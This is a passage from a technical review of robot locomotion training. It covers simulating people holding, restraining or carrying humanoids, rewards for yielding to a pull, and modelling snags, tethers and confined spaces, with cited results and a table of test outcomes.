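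People also respond to what the robot does. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) describes contact as communication, in which the person and the robot signal their intentions through force and adapt to each other. A mismatch can make the pair unstable. For example, if the robot steps back to recover its balance, the person holding it may take this for resistance and pull harder. The preset forces described earlier can't reproduce that exchange.

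Computing time is another obstacle, though a smaller one than it used to be. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm on a fixed base to pick small objects from a person's palm. They simulated the hand as a flat plate weighing 0.5 kilograms because a whole human body takes longer to simulate and complicates training. The plate was good enough for this task, since the force on the hand stayed below 10 newtons in 360 real handovers with 12 people, with a safety filter limiting the arm's speed. But the robot can only press on a flat plate, so this model can't simulate a hand gripping the robot's wrist.

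*Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) simulated a jointed human body, which a humanoid had to lift from a bed into a wheelchair. Training took about an hour on one consumer graphics card, compared with half an hour for a similar task with a ball, mostly because of the body's joints and contacts. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) ran 8,192 copies of a G1 with a simulated human partner on a single card, but only 128 when the robot also needed depth images of a lifelike body. A walking policy without cameras doesn't need those images, so computing requirements are no longer a good reason to leave people out of its training.

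Data is scarcer than computing time. Shibata and colleagues started with 1,355 recordings of people hugging, shaking hands and touching each other in other ways, but none showed anyone handling a robot. They removed 255 clips that didn't match their labels, including "lift-up" variants that the G1 could not reproduce safely, and so lost recordings that might have helped with carrying. It is also hard to tell who is touching whom in such recordings, because the two bodies hide each other. In 80 clips that the team labelled by hand, a simple distance test found 66 percent of the true contacts, but only 19 percent of the contacts it reported were real. When an AI model checked each reported contact against video, the share that were real rose to 29 percent, but the share of true contacts found fell to 57 percent.

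### From one spring to a simulated body

Margolis and colleagues represent the outside world as a spring that pulls the robot's hand towards a moving point. They vary the spring's stiffness widely, because a very soft spring acts like a constant force and a very stiff one like an immovable object. A person gently leading the robot is closer to a constant force, while a person holding it firmly is closer to an immovable object.

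The robot's response follows a spring law too. The operator sets a stiffness $K$, and a force $F$ should move the hand from its planned position to

$$p_{\text{des}} = p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{F}{K}$$

A 20-newton pull should move the hand 50 centimetres at the lowest stiffness setting, 40 newtons per metre, and 2 centimetres at the highest, 1,000. Before training, a program computes a suitable whole-body pose for each displacement. The policy still receives the original motion as its target but is rewarded for matching the displaced pose.

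This also solves the termination problem described earlier, in which an episode ends because a hand keeps the robot from its target pose. Margolis and colleagues measure the distance from the displaced pose instead, so the robot can give way without ending the episode. In simulated accidents, such as clipping a table while walking, the compliant policy pressed on the obstacle with roughly half the force of an ordinary policy. However, the program keeps the feet where the original motion puts them, so the robot learns to bend and reach when someone pulls its hand, but not to take extra steps to follow.

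Lu, Feng and colleagues attach springs to up to six points on the simulated robot (the shoulders, elbows and hands). Each spring pulls its point towards an anchor, as in the rope model but without the damper. If the robot is pressing against something, the anchor stays where contact began. If a person is moving the robot, all the anchors come from one recorded human pose close to the robot's current one, because independent forces might pull the elbow and the hand in directions that no real arm could follow. At any time, 40 percent of the simulated robots have no force on them, 30 percent have forces along one arm, 15 percent along both arms, and 15 percent at a single point. The program chooses among these cases again every five seconds.

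When someone tried to pull out of a simulated hug, the force at the robot's hand settled at about 10 newtons with Lu, Feng and colleagues' policy and more than 20 with an ordinary policy. It exceeded 13 newtons with a third policy, which had trained with forces of up to 30 newtons on the robot's hands but no reward for giving way. The team also pulled at the wrist of a real G1 with a force gauge. With their policy, the arm gave way at around the 10-newton limit the operator had set. Moving the arm took a peak of 25 newtons with the ordinary policy and 51 with the force-trained one, and both of these policies often shifted the torso instead of the arm and lost balance.

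These springs still differ from a grip because each acts in only one direction. Its force disappears when the robot's arm moves away from the contact, whereas a hand around the wrist would pull back. The forces are also weak. The program caps each at 30 newtons and their combined effect on the torso also at 30 newtons, about 9 percent of the G1's weight.

Shibata and colleagues' simulated partner is more realistic. Its body is made of capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), and its joints follow a recorded movement under PD control, like the robot's own. When the robot presses on it, the partner presses back and gives way a little. The robot earns full reward for contact forces between 5 and 50 newtons. Outside that range the reward falls, and a contact 2 newtons too weak lowers it as much as one 20 newtons too strong. Such a light penalty for excess force is questionable for a robot that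 might be struggling against someone.

The real G1 completed 31 of 50 trials, including eight of ten hugs and five of ten handshakes. But the simulated partner only replays its recording and cannot decide to tighten its arms or pull away. Shibata and colleagues leave for future work both a safe way to break off contact and interactions in which one side bears the other's weight. The policy learns where to walk and how to move its arms around a person, but the legs run an existing walking controller that does not change during this training, so the robot does not learn to keep its balance when touched.

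The table shows what each model could represent with the settings its developers used.

| Model | Holding | Restraining | Carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat plate (Mulkana and colleagues) | No, it only meets a press | No | No |
| One spring on a hand (Margolis and colleagues) | Yes, by the hand | Partly, by one hand | No, nothing supports the torso |
| Springs along both arms (Lu, Feng and colleagues) | Yes, lightly | Weakly, by one or both arms | No, the forces are too small |
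| Partner with a jointed body (Shibata and colleagues) | Yes, in hugs and linked arms | Partly, since the body blocks the robot but never tightens its grip | No, the training contains no lifting |

### Carrying the robot

No published project appears to have trained a legged robot specifically to be carried by people. Dong and colleagues come closest with their simulated rope. *Learning Human-Humanoid Coordination for Collaborative Object Carrying* (2025) addresses a different problem, in which the robot and a person carry an object together and the forces in training act on the robot's hands.

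Miller and colleagues studied the reverse case, a robot carrying a person. To imitate spasms and other sudden movements, they applied a force of 300 to 500 newtons to the simulated person's chest in a random 10% of time steps. The robot learned to hold the person more tightly, with one hand over the shoulder. People carrying a robot that kicks might also tighten their grip, which would change the forces on the robot again.

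A developer could start without simulating the carriers' bodies. Suppose two people carry a 35-kilogram G1 by the torso, and a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre represents each of them. Each carries about 172 newtons, which stretches the spring by 8.6 centimetres. If the upper ends of the springs move forward at walking pace, the robot travels with its feet off the ground. Its natural rate of bouncing is

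$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 2000}{35}} \approx 1.7 \text{ per second}$$

People take roughly two steps a second, which is close enough to the rate at which the robot naturally bounces on the springs that the carriers' steps will shake it strongly unless the springs have dampers. The developer should therefore vary stiffness and damping together and check the resulting motion. Real values are easy to get by having two people carry the robot with its motors disabled while its orientation sensor records how much it swings and bounces.

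This model covers the support and the shaking, but not a carrier who stumbles, changes grip, or pins the robot's arms against its sides.

### Resisting, yielding and stopping

Simulating realistic forces helps little if the reward encourages the wrong response. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that training with random pushes explicitly rewards stability, which biases policies towards resisting outside forces. Resistance is useful when someone bumps into the robot, but not when a person holding it back from a table wants it to give way. *CHIP* (2025) describes resisting and complying as separate lines of research, and notes that policies trained to resist, such as FALCON's, are better suited to moving heavy carts than to working alongside people.

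In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained three policies for a simulated G1 to imitate recorded movements and three to walk. In each set, one policy was trained without added forces, one with springs pulling at random parts of the body but the usual reward, and one with both the springs and a new reward. The table shows how far the robot gave way to a steady pull, and the average force when a spring pulled its wrist as it walked.

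| Training | Gave way while imitating movements | Gave way while walking (10 N at the wrist) | Spring force while walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added forces | 10.0 cm | 27.1 cm | 13.5 N |
| Added forces, usual reward | 6.8 cm | 20.0 cm | 14.4 N |
| Added forces, new reward | 18.8 cm | 39.4 cm | 10.3 N |

Adding forces during training without changing the reward made the robot stiffer than training without those forces. An auditor who finds sustained pulls in a training configuration therefore can't assume that the robot will yield to a person, and may have reason to expect it to resist.

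The new reward has three parts:

$$r = w_m\, r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, w_c\, r_{\text{force}} + r_{\text{reg}}, \qquad r_{\text{force}} = \exp\left(-\frac{|F_x| + |F_y| + |F_z|}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards following the command, $r_{\text{force}}$ rewards a low pulling force, and $r_{\text{reg}}$ covers things like smooth movement and joint limits. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the force counts, and $\beta$ sets how sharply its reward falls as the force grows. In the fully yielding version, $w_c$ is 1 and $w_m$ is 0 while something pulls on the robot, and the values swap when the pull ends. During a pull, abandoning the task doesn't reduce the robot's reward, but the reward still encourages it to move smoothly and stay on its feet.

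Yielding did not make the robot less stable. The policy with the new reward completed 99.8 percent of the movement-imitation trials, compared with about 97.5 percent for the other two. It also did better than the released policies from *SoftMimic* (about 91 percent) and *GentleHumanoid* (about 95 percent). Part of that difference is probably a coverage gap, because those two policies had trained with forces on the hands or upper body, while the test also pulled on the knees and ankles. The pulls in these trials were only 5 or 10 newtons, far less than an adult uses to drag a robot away. Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested 50 and 70 newtons, and their policy again completed the most trials.

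A policy can compensate for soft joints by moving its joint targets further, so a robot's stiffness to the touch depends mainly on its reward and training data, as Margolis and colleagues argue. Lowering the joint gains is therefore not a substitute for changing the reward.

Leng and colleagues let the operator choose between resisting and yielding. They convert the external force into a velocity and reward both objectives in the same form:

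$$r_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - v_{\text{cmd}}\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right), \qquad r_f = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v - kF_{\text{ext}}\rVert^2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is highest when the robot moves at the commanded velocity $v_{\text{cmd}}$. The second is highest when it moves in the direction of the pull, at a speed proportional to the force. The constant $k$ sets that speed, and $\sigma$ sets how strict both terms are. During training, the weights of the two terms vary and are inputs to the policy, so one policy learns the whole range of weightings. On a real Booster T1 humanoid set to yield fully, a person needed about 10 newtons to lead the robot. With the ordinary policy, the person needed more than 25 newtons, and the force often exceeded the gauge's limit of 30.

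The yielding setting also helped the simulated robot stay up. With one-second pushes of 40 newtons, it survived all 20 trials, while the ordinary policy survived 45 percent. At 50 newtons, it survived 50 percent and the ordinary policy survived none. A robot that steps along with a force doesn't have to lean against it. But the training includes only horizontal forces and turning torques, so it doesn't cover lifting. An operator also has to choose the setting in advance, since a person holding the robot with both arms can't adjust it. Yielding seems the better default where strangers may touch the robot.

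A robot can yield to a person's pull without stopping its task. In the movement-imitation version of *CompliantBot*, the recorded motion keeps running during a pull, and the robot rejoins it after release. A dancing robot trained this way would yield to people restraining it, like those in the Cupertino restaurant, and resume dancing when they let go. To make it stop, a developer has to change the command as well as the policy, for example by pausing the dance after two seconds of continuous holding.

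The robot's correct response depends on what the person is doing. The type of contact is known in simulation, so the reward can switch to match it.

| What the person does | Useful response | Reward during the contact |
|---|---|---|
| Shoves the robot | Step, recover and continue | The usual task reward |
| Leads it by the hand | Walk in the direction of the pull | Velocity that matches the pull |
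| Restrains it | Stop the task, keep balance, use little force | No task reward, and a penalty for force against the person |
| Lifts or carries it | Keep the limbs still | No walking reward, and a penalty for fast joint movement |

A robot that goes completely limp when restrained could fall on the people holding it, so it needs to keep supporting itself as long as its feet carry weight.

### Telling a shove from a grip

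Switching the reward in simulation works only if the real robot can tell the situations apart. The policy can detect a pull from joint readings, without a force sensor. By the same calculation as for the heavier hands earlier, a 20-newton force on the hand shifts the shoulder by nearly nine degrees, which is enough to detect.

The readings can't show how long the force will last. At 50 observations per second, a shove lasting a fifth of a second covers ten observations. Margolis and colleagues give their policy the last three observations, and Li, Zhu and colleagues give theirs five for walking and ten for imitating movements. With histories this short, every reading may come from the middle of the shove, which looks much like the start of a grip. The difference becomes obvious once the shove ends and the joints return towards their targets.

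The policy of Shibata and colleagues receives two seconds of joint readings, enough to cover a whole shove and much of the recovery. In principle, it could therefore detect a grip that lasts longer than any ordinary shove. None of these projects compared short and long histories for this purpose, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The policy doesn't need to distinguish a shove from a grip immediately, because giving way a little is reasonable in the first fifth of a second of either. Only the decision to abandon the task depends on how long the force lasts, and a separate program can make that decision by timing the estimated force. A walking policy with a short history could then remain unchanged.

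Such a program needs a usable force estimate. Margolis and colleagues trained an estimator on joint and orientation readings, and its average error was 4 newtons. They used this figure to set their lowest stiffness, because placing the hand within 10 centimetres of its target despite a 4-newton error requires a stiffness of at least $4/0.10 = 40$ newtons per metre. A firm grip exerts much more than 4 newtons, so 15 or 20 newtons sustained for two seconds would be a plausible starting threshold for deciding that someone is holding the hand. Leng and colleagues similarly train part of their network to reconstruct the outside force from past readings.

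A 2-kilogram bag and a person pulling down gently both load the hand with about 20 newtons, so the robot can't identify the cause from the amount of force alone. It should hold up the bag but yield to the person. The bag's load stays nearly constant apart from some swinging, while a person's pull is likely to vary, so a longer history may help here too. Opposing grips are harder to detect because two people squeezing the torso from both sides put no extra load on any joint. The robot can notice them only when it tries to move.

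A better force measurement also doesn't guarantee a good response. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested a conventional controller that received the exact simulated force and adjusted its target positions in response. Under a 10-newton pull, it gave way by 19 centimetres and completed half the trials. Their learned policy, which had no force measurement, gave way by 39 centimetres and completed every trial. Even without the force adjustment, the conventional controller completed only 75 percent of trials, so poor balance was part of the problem.

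Touch sensors on the robot's surface would show where the contact is, how large it is, and how many hands are involved, which joint readings do not. They could detect the two people squeezing the torso, and distinguish a handle in the palm from fingers around the wrist. Lu, Feng and colleagues suggest touch sensing for a narrower reason, which is that their real robot sometimes exceeded its force limit by 1 to 3 newtons. In their tests, they put pressure pads on the mannequin that the robot hugged, not on the robot. There are strong physical reasons to expect touch-sensitive skin to help with restraint, but these projects did not test it.

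Cameras are a weaker alternative at close range. When Shibata and colleagues gave their policy a standard estimate of the partner's pose from camera images, the robot made only 8 percent of intended contacts in simulated handshakes, down from 79 percent, because the estimator failed when the partner's body filled or left the view. Their own policy, which uses depth images directly, performed better, but a forward-facing camera can't detect someone who grabs the robot from behind.

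### When simple forces are enough

The argument for simple force models is that a robot without cameras or touch sensors detects a person only through the motion that the person's force causes. If training covers the right forces at the right places, it makes little difference whether a spring or a simulated hand produced them. Hardware tests support this for gentle contact. Leng and colleagues trained their robot with simple horizontal forces, and a person then led it by the arms across grass, rough ground and a soccer field. Margolis and colleagues' G1 robot picked up boxes of several widths, though its training included no boxes.

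Training with springs also takes little compute, and springs are easy to vary. Li, Zhu and colleagues trained each movement-imitation policy in about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Springs can pull in any direction at any moment, unlike a recorded partner, which repeats the movements in its clips. Shibata and colleagues needed a separate policy for each of their five interactions. For a developer whose training contains only velocity pushes, random springs on the torso and arms are probably the best first addition.

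The main objection is that a spring takes up no space. The reward in *CompliantBot* encourages the robot to move towards whatever is pulling it, since that reduces the force. The simulation has no person at the other end of the spring, so the robot never has to avoid anyone's feet in training and may step on them in a real room. A spring also can't trap an arm against the robot's body or block a leg that swings forward to recover balance. When several people restrain the robot, these obstructions may matter as much as the pull.

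Some of this can be added without a full human model. A cap on the spring's force acts like a slipping grip, because the force stops rising however far the robot moves. *CompliantBot* already has such a cap. The program can detach the spring and reattach it elsewhere to imitate a change of grip. To imitate a person holding tighter, it can stiffen the spring when the robot moves quickly. Two upright capsules where the person's legs would be make stepping forward risky in the simulation as well.

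Developers need data from people to set the values for these additions. One precaution is to train the robot against a wide range of human ability, as *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation* (2026) does for robots that help people stand up. For restraint, a developer could disable the robot's motors and ask several adults to each hold it back through a force gauge while someone else pulls it away. If most of them pull with more than 100 newtons, a training range that stops at 30 newtons leaves out the usual case.

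## Simulate snagged limbs, ropes and confined spaces

Vines, cables and furniture can hold a robot's limb as firmly as a person can, and they don't let go when the robot struggles.

### Entrapments in a forest

In *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) recorded how this happens outdoors by driving a Go2 for about 1.7 kilometres through eight woodland sites in Southampton, England. The robot trotted at up to 1 metre per second, using a camera-free policy from Unitree's reinforcement-learning code.

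When the robot got stuck, the operator kept commanding it forward for about 3 seconds so that the sensors recorded the failure, then tried to free it by remote control. If it was still stuck after 10 to 15 seconds, or if it fell, someone lifted it onto flat ground nearby. A program later searched the recordings for periods of more than 3 seconds in which the robot was at least 0.3 metres per second slower than commanded. A person checked each one against video and discarded ordinary stops and turns. The data therefore exclude snags that the robot escaped within 3 seconds.

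This left 69 events in four categories.

| Category | Events | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | 33 | A swinging leg hits something rigid, usually the edge of a fallen log. |
| Entanglement | 21 | Vegetation catches a swinging leg, most often at the knee. |
| Torso resting on an obstacle | 10 | A log or thick branch carries the body, and the feet lose their grip. |
| Soft soil | 5 | The feet sink in, and the ground drags on each leg as it swings. |

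Kirdwichai and Tarapore call the third category "suspension", but an obstacle supports the robot from below, so it differs from hanging on a rope.

On average, the Go2 got stuck every 25 metres and became entangled every 81 metres. These rates don't apply to other forests, because the project set out to collect failures. One 227-metre recording contains no failures. The Go2 is also easier to trap than robots such as ANYmal because it is lower and lighter.

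The study tested only one walking policy, so it doesn't show how many of these events better training would have prevented. Unitree's default settings, described earlier, include only flat ground and brief pushes. If this policy was trained with similar settings, its training covered none of the four categories.

### One entanglement in the joint readings

For one entanglement, Kirdwichai and Tarapore plot the difference between the torque the rear-left knee should have needed for its movement and the torque it produced. This difference, an estimate of the external torque, passed the detection threshold of 2 newton-metres during the entanglement. If the vine was pulling on the foot, 20 centimetres from the knee, the threshold corresponds to a force of 10 newtons, about 7 percent of the robot's weight. A foot on the ground carries roughly seven times as much during a trot, so a snag is easy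 to miss unless the calculation separates swinging legs from standing ones.

The detection method comes from *Proprioception and reaction for walking among entanglements* (Yim, Ren and colleagues, 2023), which combined it with a handwritten reflex for another four-legged robot. When the estimated torque at a swinging leg's hip or knee exceeds 2 newton-metres, the controller lifts the foot while pressing the lower leg lightly forward, so that the obstacle slides down and off the foot. The robot got past elastic cords, a rope, a rigid bar and a combination of these in all 12 attempts, and through a soccer net in two of four. With the ordinary controller, it got stuck on the first elastic cord in all three attempts.

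In the forest data, the same detector found only 16.81 percent of what it should have. This is presumably a percentage of individual readings, because 16.81 percent of the 21 entanglements isn't a whole number. Kirdwichai and Tarapore attribute the poor result to the method's assumption that the torso moves steadily, which often fails on uneven ground. They know of no other method designed to detect entangled legs from joint readings.

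### Getting up from under an obstacle

*ROOF* trained the G1 to get up from under a plate and then tested it under objects not used in training. The policy receives only joint, orientation and rotation readings. It first learned to get up on open ground. In the final stage, half of the 4,096 simulated robots stayed on open ground, a quarter lay under a plate that could only move up and down, and a quarter lay under a loose plate. Both plates measured 90 by 64 centimetres.

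The robot often has to make room before it can stand, so the developers rewarded partial progress. For each part $i$ of the robot under the plate, the program calculates how far that part would have to move along each horizontal axis to clear the plate's edge, and adds up the shorter distances:

$$D = \sum_i \min(o_{ix},\, o_{iy})$$

A forearm that needs to move 10 centimetres sideways or 30 centimetres forward adds 10 centimetres to $D$. The policy earns a reward each time $D$ falls below its lowest value so far in the episode, so it can't collect points by moving in and out. The reward doesn't specify a direction, and the policy also earns it when the robot lowers $D$ by pushing the plate away.

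In simulation, the robot got up from under the vertically moving plate in 88.5 percent of trials, compared with 18.9 percent without the rewards for making room. Under loose plates of various sizes and weights, the corresponding rates were 98.6 and 83.0 percent. These figures are slightly higher than a typical training run would give, because the developers reported the best saved policy from several runs.

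The real G1 got up in 95 of 150 attempts under obstacles.

| Scene | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Open ground | 20 of 20 |
| Single loose board | 10 of 13 |
| Table | 27 of 35 |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 |
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 |
| Block with loose planks | 8 of 10 |
| Pieces of timber | 19 of 33 |
| Board and ladder | 7 of 29 |

The robot succeeded 77 percent of the time with both the loose board and the table, although the board was the object most similar to the training plates. An unfamiliar object was therefore not a problem in itself. The robot could get out from under the table as it had practised, by moving sideways until nothing was above it and then standing up.

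This behaviour caused the problem with the ladder, because an arm could slip between the rungs as the robot pushed up. A rung then caught the forearm as the robot rose, and the robot either lifted the ladder with it or stalled with its shoulder and elbow trapped. To get free, it would probably have had to lower itself and pull the arm back out. Training never required that movement because it used a solid plate, which has no openings.

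*ROOF* gives two explanations. Training with a single plate doesn't include limbs trapped by rungs or in gaps between objects, and the policy's sensor readings don't explicitly represent the shape of what it is touching. The paper suggests training with several interacting objects and adding cameras or touch sensors. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them because it included no policy that was trained with a ladder or had touch sensors.

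The training already penalized joints that push hard for a long time without moving, which is one response to being trapped. The penalty helped only a little. In the worst 5 percent of simulated trials, the most heavily loaded joint still spent at least 16 of 23 seconds near its torque limit while barely moving, compared with at least 21 seconds without the penalty.

### Why snags are hard to simulate

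#### Thin, flexible objects

A simulator usually represents a cable as a chain of short pieces. If stiff springs connect the pieces, a simple solver stays stable only with time steps of up to about

$$\Delta t_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

where $m$ is the mass of one piece and $k$ is the stiffness of one spring. Take a cable that weighs 50 grams per metre and stretches by 1 percent under a pull of 50 newtons. Cut into 1-centimetre pieces, it has an $m$ of 0.5 grams and a $k$ of 500,000 newtons per metre. The longest stable step is about 0.03 milliseconds, roughly 160 times shorter than the 5-millisecond steps in the walking simulation described at the start.

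Recent work on robot arms has made computing time much less of an obstacle to simulating ropes. *SILO* (2026) approximates a cable as rigid pieces connected by joints, which removes the stiff springs and runs fast enough for large-scale training. *Point It, Strike It* (2026) uses a different solver with 100 small steps for every control step. It simulates 8,192 ropes at once and produces over a million rope movements an hour on one graphics card. Neither project simulates a rope wrapped around a walking robot's leg, but computing time alone is no longer a good reason to leave ropes out of training.

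#### Contacts

A foot that swings at 2 metres per second moves 10 millimetres in a 5-millisecond simulation step. It can therefore pass through a 5-millimetre cord undetected, unless the simulator checks the foot's path between steps.

Friction also makes the result very sensitive to how the cord lies. If a cord wraps around a limb through an angle $\theta$ (in radians), and something holds its loose end with a force $T_0$, the cord can resist a pull of up to

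$$T = T_0\, e^{\mu\theta}$$

before it slips. With a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.5 and 1 newton on the loose end, half a turn resists about 5 newtons, a full turn 23, and two turns 535. A simulated cord that loses half a turn because of a small contact error may release a leg that a real one would hold.

*DeformX* (2026) provides some evidence that such errors matter. Its developers trained a policy in each of two simulators to make a robot arm swing a rope at a target. Both policies were accurate in simulation, but only the one from the simulator with more accurate bending, twisting and contact worked reliably on the real arm. Fast swinging magnifies errors, so simulating a vine that slowly pulls tight may require less accuracy. In *Robustness without Wrinkles* (2026), Li, Fang and colleagues smoothed the contacts in their rope and cloth simulator to make planning easier, and still moved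 a real rope over an obstacle.

#### The variety of snags

The number of possible snags is manageable if a few numbers can describe each one. Four legs, five heights on the leg, eight directions, five lengths of slack and ten moments in the stride give 8,000 combinations, which 4,096 simulated robots can cover in two rounds of episodes. Forked branches, loops, ladder rungs and gaps between planks are harder because each has its own shape and requires a different way out.

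#### What the policy can sense

Joint readings don't show what is holding a limb. A torque of 2 newton-metres at the knee could come from 10 newtons at the foot or 40 newtons 5 centimetres below the knee. Hip readings narrow down the possibilities, but several contacts at once can produce the same torques as a single one.

Yim and colleagues argue that a robot can react without solving this problem, because knowing that something ahead is resisting the leg is enough to trigger the reflex. Their laboratory results support this for cords and bars that can slide off the foot. They say the reflex fails if the leg gets stuck on something as it retracts. A hooked forearm is similarly difficult because the robot has to move it in the right direction to free it.

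### Substitutes for a simulated snag

Until developers can simulate vines and ladders well, they can use simpler elements that reproduce part of a snag.

#### Locking a joint

The easiest substitute is to lock one of the leg's joints partway through an episode. *Saving the Limping* (2022) did this by narrowing the joint's permitted range to a small interval around a random angle. In *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots*, Hou, Tu and colleagues (2024) trained separate policies for healthy, locked and unpowered joints. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) locked both joints in a leg of a simulated six-legged robot at whatever angles they had reached, without resetting the robot.

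A policy trained with locked joints learns that a leg may stop following commands, but a lock fixes the foot relative to the torso, while a vine fixes it relative to the ground. A robot with a locked knee can limp away, but an entangled robot that tries this pulls the vine tighter. All these projects also study damage, for which limping on is the right response. To imitate a snag, the developer would at least have to release the lock when the robot backs up.

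Training with unpowered motors is an even poorer match, because the joint then swings freely. But it shows that a policy can detect a problem with one leg and change its gait. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) weakened one random joint from a random moment until the end of each episode. The weakened joint had a quarter of its normal torque at the start of training, and this was reduced to zero as the policy improved. Their real 68-kilogram robot kept walking on flat ground after its rear-left knee lost power. Most of the benefit from memory came from giving the policy one previous observation in addition to the current one, so detecting an unresponsive leg may not require a long history.

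Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, trained a Go2 with separate expert networks for different leg failures and another network to identify the failure from recent readings. They also adjusted the reward to suit the failure. For example, the robot gets no reward for keeping its torso at the normal height when two legs have failed, because it then has to drag its body. Training for snags needs a similar change, since a robot can't follow a forward command while a cable is holding its foot.

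#### Tying a foot to the ground

The closest simple substitute for a vine or cable is a tether, which the developer can build from the one-sided rope spring described earlier by attaching it to a foot or shin and anchoring it to the ground. If the tether alone has to stop a robot of mass $m$ moving at speed $v$, the peak force is about

$$F = v\sqrt{k m}$$

If a 15-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second is caught by a rope with a stiffness $k$ of 250 newtons per metre, similar to that of Yim and colleagues' elastic cords at small stretches, the peak force is about 61 newtons. With a stiff rope of 5,000 newtons per metre, it is about 274 newtons, almost twice the robot's weight. A developer should therefore vary stiffness widely, along with slack, attachment height and breaking force.

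The rule for releasing the tether matters most. If the tether holds until the time limit whatever the robot does, the policy can learn only to brace. If it releases at random, the policy may learn to wait. A better rule is to release it once the foot has moved back towards the anchor and risen above a set height, which is roughly how the handwritten reflex frees a leg. The robot can then resume walking and collect its usual reward, so training reinforces backing off.

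No published project from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a walking policy this way. The nearest example is *Robust Ladder Climbing with a Quadrupedal Robot* (2024), which tested ANYmal by pulling on a rope tied to its front foot during a climb but didn't include the rope in training.

#### Drag and random forces on the leg

Added drag suits water, mud and dense grass. *GenTe* (2025) simulates wading by applying drag and buoyancy to the submerged part of each leg, and also adds the resistance of soft ground such as sand. Drag in water follows

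$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, C_d\, A\, v^2$$

where $\rho$ is the water's density, $C_d$ depends on the leg's shape, $A$ is the area that faces the flow, and $v$ is the leg's speed. A leg with 100 square centimetres under water and a $C_d$ of 1 meets 20 newtons at 2 metres per second, 5 newtons at half that speed, and nothing when it stops. A vine does the reverse, with almost no resistance until it is taut and a large one when the leg has stopped. Drag is therefore a reasonable substitute for the soft-soil events in the forest, but a poor one for the entanglements.

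Random forces on a foot can oppose a leg that isn't moving. *Action-Informed Estimation and Planning* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to push clutter off stairs with one foot. It applied random forces to that foot instead of simulating the objects, because simulating rigid contacts takes a lot of computing. This teaches the robot to keep moving its foot towards the target despite resistance, which is useful for pushing a box but is the wrong response to a cable.

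#### Random clutter and confined spaces

Rigid obstacles are easy to generate in simulation, and they reproduce many of the ways a robot trips. *Robust Robot Walker* (2024) trained a four-legged robot to get past thin bars, poles and small pits that its camera usually misses. *CTBC* (2025) trained a two-legged robot with wheels to lift a leg when the contact force exceeds a threshold. The real robot got out of a hole 10 centimetres deep without cameras.

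Clutter in training is most useful when the robot can't see all of it. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) hid half the obstacles and pits from a policy that chooses the direction and speed for ANYmal's walking controller. In simulation, the trained robot reached its target more than 80 percent of the time even when every obstacle was invisible. After touching an obstacle, it backed off and stepped sideways. A version that had seen every obstacle in training did much worse. Jin and colleagues conclude that such a policy must meet some unseen obstacles in training to learn to react to them.

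A simulator can model walls and low ceilings with the same rigid shapes it uses for clutter. Raj, Das and Xiao, in *Robot Squid Game*, generate tunnels automatically to train four-legged robots. *Collision-Free Humanoid Traversal in Cluttered Indoor Scenes* (2026) combines pieces of scanned rooms with generated obstacles. Gonzalez and Sentis (2026), in *Whole-Body Planning for Humanoids Navigating Confined Spaces via Self-Collision Avoidance References*, plan a path for the G1's whole body and then train a policy to follow it. The two humanoid projects teach the robot to avoid touching its surroundings, which reduces snags but gives it little practice at being wedged. To provide that practice, some episodes have to start with a limb between two objects.

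Another option is to collect data outdoors. In *VAPOR*, Weerakoon, Sathyamoorthy and colleagues (2023) trained a navigation system for Spot on about four hours of real driving through vegetation, partly because realistic simulations may not be available. When the system detects that vines are trapping the robot, it backs the robot up with little turning, since turning wraps the vines more tightly. The system changes only where the robot goes, not how its legs move, so it can be added to an existing walking controller.

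The table matches the forest events and the hooked arm with the most suitable substitute.

| Real event | Most suitable substitute | Related training from 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trip over a log | Rigid clutter that the robot can't see | *CTBC*, on a robot with wheels |
| Vine or cable around a leg | Foot tether that releases when the robot backs off | None known with a tether |
| Torso resting on a log | Starts with the torso on an obstacle and the feet partly unloaded | FR-Net, for robots that start on their backs on beams |
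| Feet in soft soil | Drag on the legs | *GenTe* |
| Arm hooked by a ladder rung | Several objects with openings, and starts with an arm inside one | None known; *ROOF* used solid plates |

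## Test for conditions missing from training

Adding hands, ropes and tethers to the simulation covers only the conditions someone thought of, and the policy may still not have learned to handle them. Testing the finished policy can reveal both problems before the robot is deployed. Most tests are easy to run in simulation, but a test built from the training code has the same omissions as the training, so if the training had no ropes, the test can't show how the robot behaves on one.

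### Transfer to a second simulator

A common early test is to run the policy, unchanged, in another simulator that computes contacts and motor behaviour differently. The policy's success rate can drop sharply. In *PolySim* (2025), a humanoid policy trained in the simulator Isaac Gym had a success rate of 100 percent there and 32 percent in Isaac Sim. Training in both Isaac Gym and Genesis raised the rate in Isaac Sim to 83 percent.

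*Walk the PLANC* (Dai, Compton and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of a policy that walks a G1 over stepping stones. In the training simulator, the full version and two simplified ones all crossed flat stones at least 99.8 percent of the time. In a second simulator, MuJoCo, a version with a fixed step duration misplaced its feet and sometimes had both in the air. A version that didn't regulate the body's vertical speed drifted sideways.

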